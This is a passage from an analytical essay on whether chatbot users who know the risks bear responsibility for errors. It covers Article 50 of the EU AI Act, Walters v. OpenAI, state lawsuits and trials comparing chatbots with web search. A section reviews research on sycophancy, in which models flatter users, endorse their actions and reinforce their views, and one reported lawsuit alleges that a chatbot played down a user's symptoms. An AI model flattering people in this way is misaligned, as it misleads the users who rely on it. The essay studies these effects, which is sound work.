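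The benefit therefore depends on reading the source, which takes effort. In a May 2025 survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, only 14 said they always verified answers and 39 said they never did. Some of the interviewees asked for an excerpt from the source next to each claim so they would not have to search a whole page.

An excerpt from a source page could help more than a warning because it can make checking easier. In the simple model used earlier, checking a low-stakes answer saved the user 0.8 units on average but took 2 units of effort. If an excerpt lets her check equally well with 0.5 units of effort, checking becomes worthwhile. A general warning leaves the effort at 2 units and gives her no new information about the error rate. The check will catch fewer errors if the excerpt is not genuine or comes from an unreliable page.

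Premise 4 is mostly right about general disclaimers, which have at best a small effect, but it understates how much other measures can help. Corrections work when someone can supply them, and signals about a specific answer can help if they are accurate, but a chatbot's standard notice provides neither.

### What Article 50 requires

European law mostly takes the deception-based concern as its starting point. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to disclose that people are dealing with AI or looking at its output. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* sets out these duties, among others:

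| Duty | Who has it | What it tells a knowing user |
|---|---|---|
| Inform people that they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious | Providers, such as the company that makes a chatbot | Something she already knows |
| Mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it | Providers | Where a text came from, if she has a way to detect the mark |
| Label deepfakes, and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Organisations and professionals that use AI | That AI wrote or altered something she may not have asked for |

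The duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply with the marking duty, a grace period that has just ended. An amendment to the Act postponed the deadlines for high-risk AI systems but not the start of Article 50, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The European Commission (2026) prepared guidelines on the article in July and planned to adopt them formally once all the translations were ready. Companies must comply in the meantime, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

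The Commission hopes that telling people they are dealing with AI will help them decide how much to trust it. This could work for someone who has mistaken a chatbot for a human adviser. Someone who already knows she is using a chatbot needs to learn how often it is wrong about questions like hers, or whether this particular answer is doubtful, and the notice contains neither. The rules partly account for this, because providers don't have to give the notice if a reasonably well-informed and observant person would realise that she is talking to AI.

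Article 50 may help more with AI output that people did not ask for, but it has gaps. Text that a person has properly reviewed needs no label, and the Act does not cover private individuals who post AI content for non-commercial reasons. The duty to inform people covers only systems designed for a two-way exchange, so it may not apply to a summary above search results. The experiments above suggest that even a label that readers see may correct their idea of who wrote a text without making the text much less persuasive.

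### *Walters v. OpenAI*

A US court has already considered how a user's awareness that a chatbot is unreliable affects the company's liability. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. As Tedone (2026) recounts in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, ChatGPT failed several times and then invented an accusation of embezzlement against Mark Walters, a radio host. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia and lost in May 2025.

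*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman, 2025) sets out the court's three separate reasons for its ruling. The most relevant to knowing use is that the answer was not defamatory, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it to state "actual facts". Riehl had seen OpenAI's disclaimers, knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, and knew that the lawsuit was more recent than the version of ChatGPT he was using. He established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

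The court's other reasons concerned fault and damage. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would hallucinate. The court replied that this argument would make a developer liable for every mistake, however much care it took. The court also counted OpenAI's warnings to users among its efforts to avoid harm. Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damage.

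The first reason is convincing for Riehl, who did not believe the answer, but it is harder to extend to other users. The court thought a reasonable user who knew about hallucinations would not believe such an answer without trying to verify it. In experiments, people often follow wrong answers without checking them, although many users know that chatbots err. A court can reasonably hold people to a higher standard than their usual behaviour, but it should not assume that a disclaimer stopped them from believing what they read.

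The case also involves harm to someone other than the user. In defamation law, a reader's disbelief matters because a statement that nobody believes does little damage to a reputation. A user who becomes ill after following a wrong drug dose evidently believed the answer, and the question is whether she should have. Goldman thinks the ruling offers only limited guidance because Walters's case was so weak. But he points out that if disclaimers alone can defeat defamation claims over hallucinations, courts have little left to decide in such lawsuits.

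### The states' lawsuits

Several American states have since sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, which focus on what a company led people to expect. Florida sued first, in June 2026. The state attorney general's *Complaint* (2026) describes ads in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, and alleges that the ads do not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong. It also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promoting GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket".

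Florida law treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to her detriment. A notice inside the app may therefore not be enough if advertising has already persuaded her that the product is reliable. Florida also argues that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the harm. OpenAI could answer that users who have read the notice can avoid some of the harm by checking the chatbot's answers, at least those that are easy to look up.

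Some of Florida's evidence is weaker than it looks. The attorney general cites the BBC and EBU audit as showing that chatbots make errors on about 45% of questions about world events. That figure includes sourcing faults and other issues, and fewer than half of the answers it counts had significant accuracy problems.

Eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October: Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose known risks. They also allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to imitate compassion so that users would trust it. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) adds the allegation that OpenAI misled people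 into thinking it tested ChatGPT adequately. California sued in November, also alleging deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

These are allegations, and much of what the states describe concerns children, suicide and violence rather than factual errors. OpenAI responded to the October suits by citing its protections for young users, including parental controls, and said it would work with the states on industry-wide policies.

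### Whether knowing use shifts responsibility

One argument for holding users responsible is that they often know what is at stake and can decide whether to check an answer. A chatbot may have no way to tell whether someone wants the date of a battle for a pub quiz or for a textbook. If companies had to pay for every error, they might also withdraw useful products or refuse to answer many questions, and users would lose correct answers as well as wrong ones. Gibson Dunn, the law firm that defended OpenAI against Walters, argued that OpenAI leads the industry in reducing hallucinations and takes great care to warn users about those that remain.

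The company can also test its product on thousands of questions and, in some cases, compute how confident the model is in an answer. A user who knows only that chatbots make mistakes has much less information for judging an answer. Companies also decide how warm and assured their chatbots sound, which can make people less likely to doubt them.

Some people may not know the risks. In December 2025, a group of attorneys general asked AI companies to do more for users "who may not realize the dangers", according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025). People harmed indirectly by a false answer, such as a client whose lawyer relied on it, never accepted the risk.

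A chatbot may also contradict its own warnings. EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* describes a suit by a user who nearly died of a blood clot in the lung. He alleges that ChatGPT first told him to see a doctor, but in later conversations dropped this advice, suggested specific drugs and played down his symptoms. If this is true, the later conversations gave him a reason to disregard the warning.

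Robin Feldman, a law professor at UC Law San Francisco, told the Daily Journal that the central question in such cases is whether AI models are more like libraries or active advisers. People expect to judge a library's books for themselves, but they pay an adviser partly to avoid having to make such judgments. Feldman said courts will also have to decide whether a product was defective or the user misused it, and whether the warnings were sufficient.

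In most American states, a court in a negligence case can reduce an injured person's compensation in proportion to her share of the fault. A user who knew that a chatbot made errors could therefore receive less without losing her claim. How much her knowledge should count depends on what the warning told her. If a chatbot gave a voter a registration deadline but said that it could not confirm the date and linked to the election office, she would bear much of the blame for relying on it anyway. She would bear less if she had seen only the notice that appears under every answer.

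## Whether people who consult chatbots end up worse informed

The argument's fifth premise is that people who consult chatbots end up worse informed than if they had used the sources that chatbots replaced. This is a claim about the overall effect of consulting chatbots, so assessing it means counting right answers as well as wrong ones, whereas a court hearing a case about one wrong answer can leave aside the right answers that other users received.

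### The right comparison

The harm from voluntary use is the difference between what people believe after asking a chatbot and what they would have believed after using the displaced source, multiplied by the number of people who ask. Counting only false beliefs, this gives

harm = N × (C − D),

where N is the number of people who ask, C is the share who hold a false belief after asking the chatbot, and D is the share who would otherwise have held one. An audit of a chatbot's answers helps to estimate C but contains no information about D.

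Suppose 1,000 voters in each of two towns ask a chatbot for a registration deadline. In each town it gives 100 of them the wrong date, and they believe it. The towns differ only in what the voters would have done without the chatbot (all the numbers are invented):

| Without the chatbot | Share who end up with a wrong date | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web | 8% | 300 voters, 24 wrong | 300 voters, 24 wrong |
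| Phone the election office | 2% | 700 voters, 14 wrong | 100 voters, 2 wrong |
| Guess | 40% | None | 600 voters, 240 wrong |
| Total wrong without the chatbot | | 38 | 266 |
| Total wrong with the chatbot | | 100 | 100 |

An audit would find that the chatbot has the same 10% error rate in both towns, but it raises the number of voters with a wrong date by 62 in Town A and lowers it by 166 in Town B.

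A fair test has to measure true beliefs as well as false ones, because counting only false beliefs can also make a chatbot look worse than it is. If the 600 guessers in Town B had started with no date in mind, the chatbot would have given 540 a true belief and 60 a false one, but the count would include only the 60.

Most of CNTI's interviewees used a chatbot in addition to their usual sources. Whether people who do this end up worse informed depends on how well informed they would be with those sources alone.

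Nobody can observe what a particular user would have done without the chatbot, so researchers randomly assign some people a chatbot and others a search engine or nothing, then compare what the groups know afterwards.

### Trials of political knowledge

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, led one such comparison. In *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) first surveyed 2,499 eligible voters in the four days after the British general election of July 2024. Of those who used chatbots, 32% had asked one about current affairs or politics in the previous four weeks, or about 13% of eligible voters. The question covered British current affairs in general, so some of these users may not have asked about the election. When asked separately where they got political information, 9%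 named chatbots and 54% named television.

The researchers then ran randomised trials with 2,858 people. In the main trial, 1,147 people rated their agreement with 16 statements on a scale from 1 to 7. The statements were about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy, and half were true and half false. Each person researched two of the subjects with either a search engine or one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model), then rated the statements again.

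Chatbot users and search engine users both learned a little. Among chatbot users, agreement with true statements rose by 0.13 points and agreement with false ones fell by 0.18. Among search engine users, the changes were 0.08 and 0.10. In the statistical model, the difference between the groups was close to zero. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, and search engine users in about 20.

The trial is good evidence against a large loss of knowledge, but it does not establish that chatbots and search are equally good. Luettgau and colleagues had decided in advance to treat any effect between −0.05 and 0.05 in their model as practically zero. They estimated the difference between chatbots and search at 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13, which is too wide to show that the two were equivalent. Doing research at all had an effect of 0.26, so chatbots could have been anywhere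 from about a third less effective than search to 50% more effective.

The trial also covered only one country, four issues and short sessions. People have written about all four issues at length, and language models tend to be most reliable on such topics, so the result may not apply to questions about, for example, a local registration deadline. The chatbots used 2024 models, and Luettgau and colleagues note that newer ones can usually search the web. Many search engines now put an AI summary above their results, so someone who switches from a search engine to a chatbot today may already have been reading AI-written answers.

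The AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* says concerns about chatbots and elections may be "somewhat exaggerated", which is a fair reading of the trial for questions about well-known issues. It still advises people to check other sources where they can.

Two American experiments had similar results. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey gave nationally representative samples ChatGPT, Google or no help, and tested what they learned about crime rates and vaccine safety. People with ChatGPT learned more than those with no help and about as much as those with Google. They also understood the material they had researched better than the Google users did. The group without help represents people who would not otherwise have looked anything up, for whom the chatbot was a clear gain.

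### Depth of learning and unequal gains

Someone can learn which statements are true without understanding a subject well. In experiments by Melumad and Yun with 10,462 participants, people who searched the web developed deeper knowledge than people who read chatbot summaries, according to Science News' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*.

Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, looked for a similar effect on debated topics and did not find one. They asked 194 people to list arguments for and against a proposal, such as banning bottled water, and then to research it with either a search engine or a chatbot that used GPT-5 mini. Afterwards, the two groups listed similar numbers of new arguments and explained their own positions about equally well. With fewer than 100 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference, so it does not refute the larger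 study. Even if people learn less deeply from chatbots, they do not necessarily end up with more false beliefs.

Kokil Jaidka and colleagues at the National University of Singapore found less favourable results on false beliefs. For *The News with ChatGPT*, they had 921 people in the US and India look for political news in one of four ways, some using GPT-4o and some using Google News. The GPT-4o users reported learning more but were worse at telling false information from true, particularly when they used a conversational chatbot. Women and non-binary participants gained more knowledge than men, but their ability to recognise false information also fell further.

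This combination would be troubling, since people who feel better informed have less reason to check. But the experiment differed from ordinary chatbot use. In *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps*, Jaidka and Furniturewala explain that their chatbot had the test questions in advance, along with a selection of news articles, and acted as a tutor that helped people reason towards the answers. About 95% of the participants in India also had a master's degree or a doctorate, so the gender difference may not hold for the wider population.

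How much people learn also seems to depend on how they engage with the chatbot. In *Learning Through Dialogue*, Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka (2026) analysed 397 conversations that 152 people had with a chatbot of the same design. Fuller explanations from the chatbot were associated with larger gains in knowledge only insofar as users engaged with them, which the researchers judged from words that express reasoning, insight or doubt. Long conversations mainly helped reflective people who already felt able to understand politics.

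These are correlations, and the study had no group that used a search engine. People who think hard about what they read probably also learn more from newspapers. Still, an average gain of zero compared with search could result from gains for reflective users and losses for others.

### A trial of medical advice

In medicine, chatbots have done worse on one important measure than the source people would otherwise have used. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems that could arise at home, such as a student getting a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants named the conditions they thought relevant and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each case, and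 other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

Some participants had to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web before answering. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge. This comparison is close to the one premise 5 requires.

When the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group did better, with odds of naming a relevant condition 1.76 times as high as those of the chatbot users. If a third of chatbot users named one, for example, that would mean about 47% of the control group did.

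Chatbot users understood their supposed illness less well, but they were not clearly more likely to make the wrong decision about where to seek help. Overall, 43% of the choices were right, and both groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

The conversations show where the models' knowledge got lost:

| Who named at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
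| The model, given the full description | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant, in the final answer | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% |

Part of the loss came from what participants told the model. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only some of the relevant symptoms, though in seven of those the user mentioned more later. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be due to stress, which left the model little room to suggest anything else.

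The models also made mistakes. Two users gave very similar descriptions of the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

An even larger loss occurred when participants chose between the models' suggestions. On average, the models mentioned 2.21 conditions in a conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of these were correct, so they did hardly better than if they had chosen from the suggestions at random.

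Participants followed wrong answers, but many also failed to use correct ones, which is a different failure from the one in premise 4. A warning that chatbots make mistakes could make this worse by giving people another reason to disregard a correct suggestion.

It also helps explain why the medical result differs from the political ones. Someone who asks whether immigration raises crime has given the model all the information required to answer. A patient consulting a chatbot has to know which symptoms matter, whereas a doctor would ask about the ones she leaves out.

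The models in the trial date from 2024, and today's are more accurate. But even the older models did well when they had all the facts, so a lack of medical knowledge was not the main problem. Newer models will help patients more if they ask better questions and make the most likely answer clearer. Bean and colleagues did not test whether newer models do this. They also used invented cases of fairly common conditions, so participants felt none of the fear that might lead a real patient to describe her symptoms more or less carefully.

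The trial may understate the harm to people who would otherwise have seen a doctor, because few people in the control group had a source as good as a doctor. But the surveys of health users suggest that many people consult a chatbot to prepare for an appointment, not to replace one.

### When the displaced source misleads

Web search, the usual alternative to a chatbot, can also leave people worse informed. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity*, tested the common advice to look a story up before believing it. According to Scimex's *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it*, 3,006 people in one experiment rated the accuracy of recent news stories, and some were encouraged to search online first. Those who searched were 19% more likely to rate false stories as true. If 30 in 100 people would have believed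 a false story without searching, about 36 would have believed it after searching. Four further experiments had consistent results.

Searching increased belief in false stories most among people whose searches returned low-quality information. When a false story is new, a search can lead mostly to other sites that repeat it, a problem known as a data void. Aslett and colleagues found that searching also increased belief in true stories from low-quality sources.

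A chatbot drawing on the same poor pages could repeat the same mistake, but in NPR and NewsGuard's test, chatbots challenged false stories more often than search results did. The test measured answers, not beliefs, so it cannot show that chatbot users would have ended up better informed. It does suggest that for new false stories, unlike registration deadlines, D in the formula may be higher than C.

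The way people phrase their searches can also mislead them. Someone who looks up the health risks of caffeine, for example, will mostly find risks and little about its benefits. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) found that such narrow searches on Google, ChatGPT and the AI-powered version of Bing reinforce what people already believe. Changing the software to return broader results worked better than trying to change users' habits.

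### Answers that agree with the user

Chatbots may reinforce beliefs more strongly than search engines because they can agree with a user directly. Researchers use the term *sycophancy* for a model's tendency to flatter people and tell them what they want to hear. This tendency matters for premise 5 because someone who likes agreeable answers may choose a chatbot over a source that would have corrected her.

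In *The Chat-Chamber Effect*, Jacob, Kerrigan and Bastos (2025) use the term "chat-chamber" for what happens when a chatbot gives a false answer that fits a user's existing views and the user doesn't check it. They asked 114 people in India and Ireland to find openly LGBTQ elected politicians, using either ChatGPT (with GPT-3.5) or Google. On a question about members of India's state legislatures, ChatGPT gave a correct answer to three of the 25 Indian participants who used it, while only one of the 25 who used Google got it wrong. Most of ChatGPT's wrong answers were that there had never been such a politician, and others contained invented names.

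The researchers then interviewed 23 participants, most of them in their twenties. Some believed ChatGPT's false claims that particular politicians were gay, because the claims fitted their impression of the person or of growing social acceptance. Few had checked the answers. Participants often knew they were giving up accuracy for convenience but were not very concerned, which makes them a fairly clear case of knowing use.

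For questions like these, GPT-3.5 left people worse informed than Google would have. The facts were obscure, and the model could not look them up. It is less clear whether people believed the answers because they found them agreeable. Interviewees also praised ChatGPT for being quick, detailed and definite, and the study had no comparable group that received false answers they disliked. Most participants were sympathetic to LGBTQ people, so a false claim that India had never elected an LGBTQ politician was unlikely to please them.

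Experiments that vary a chatbot's agreeableness provide a better test. People often say they want truthful AI, but an agreeable assistant can be more pleasant to use. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot. Asked to choose one to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. Those who did were more likely than the others to feel that it understood them best, but no more likely to think it gave the most useful advice.

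Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4 mini. When a simulated user kept disputing the chatbots' answers, the version instructed to put accuracy before agreement was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one. They then had 200 people discuss policies such as a four-day week with these chatbots, and another 198 get feedback on emails they had written. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and trusted it less than the ordinary version.

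But participants did not like the sycophantic versions significantly more than the ordinary one, and the version they used did not affect how often they changed their opinions. Companies therefore have a reason to avoid making chatbots blunt, but not necessarily to make them more flattering than they already are.

### Whether flattery distorts beliefs

A chatbot's agreement can mislead even a person who reasons well. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) explains this with a game in which players see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. The true rule is that all three numbers are even, but a player might guess that they must also go up by two.

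Suppose she considers these two rules equally likely, and one in ten sequences of even numbers goes up by two. The chatbot then shows her 8-10-12. If it had picked a sequence at random from those that obey the true rule, this one would be ten times as likely under her rule as under the broader one. She would then be right to raise her confidence in her rule from 50% to 91%, and to 99% after a second such example.

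If the chatbot instead picked the numbers to match her guess, she would have seen something like 8-10-12 under either rule. The examples are then no evidence for her guess, so her confidence should have stayed at 50%. Her reasoning is sound, but she is wrong about how the chatbot chose its examples.

Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play a version of this game. Only 5.9% of those who used an ordinary version of GPT-5.1 found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random sequences of even numbers. The ordinary chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as one instructed to be sycophantic. The experiment shows that agreement can prevent learning. It doesn't show whether people would have learned more elsewhere, because few real sources provide random examples of the truth and nobody in the experiment worked without a chatbot.

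Sycophancy can also make political opinions more extreme. In experiments with 3,285 people, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*) found that short conversations with sycophantic chatbots left people more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that disagreed with them had the opposite effect. Participants considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeing ones highly biased. The one-sided choice of facts made people more extreme, while the validation made the conversations enjoyable. A user could therefore end up with a distorted view even if every fact she read was true.

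*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models, when asked for personal advice, endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. They were also more inclined to use that chatbot again. Someone who would otherwise have asked a frank friend could be worse off.

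Most of these experiments compare a sycophantic chatbot with a less sycophantic one, but premise 5 requires a comparison with whatever people would have used instead. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) came closer by including a group that used no chatbot. Its 1,500 participants each made 10 of 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest money, what to give to a stranger or how to revise an estimate. They first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot before choosing.

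The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together with the chatbot than without it. On questions with a correct answer, chatbot users also became slightly more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

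A likely explanation is that even a biased answer can contain something the user had not thought of. If a chatbot gives a user five arguments for her view and three against, and she had already thought of the five but none of the three, she may become less sure of her view. A chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic brought people's views together less, but it still did not leave them further apart than having no chatbot. Participants also found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable.

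Conlon and Schwardmann also point out that in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, models affected political attitudes only when given special instructions. In a separate trial with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues found that instructions to support users' existing beliefs made no difference to what people learned. Flattery does cause errors, but in the chatbots most people use, useful information seems to outweigh it on many questions. The main exceptions are probably questions on which users supply all the facts, such as who was to blame for a quarrel.

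### Where the premise holds

Premise 5 is not well supported as a general claim. On widely discussed public issues, people seem to learn about as much from a chatbot as from a web search, and more than from not looking anything up. The premise is more plausible for obscure or local facts that have a reliable official source, and for problems where the user does not know which details, such as symptoms, to mention.

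The same chatbot answer can help a patient who has no doctor and harm one who asks the chatbot instead of seeing a doctor. People who can get good advice elsewhere could lose the most by relying on a chatbot, but they can also check its answers most easily.

Whether chatbots leave people worse informed about voting logistics depends partly on how many users would otherwise have guessed. To estimate this roughly, suppose users believe every answer and 13.9% of answers contain a false or outdated fact, as in Gardner's October sample. Suppose also that 1% of people who consult the official website end up with a false belief, compared with 40% of those who guess. If everyone who asks the chatbot would otherwise have done one or the other, the chatbot reduces false beliefs only if more than about a third of them would have guessed (0.129 ÷ 0.39 = 33%). Researchers have measured chatbots' error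 rates many times, but no one seems to have measured the share of users who would otherwise have guessed.
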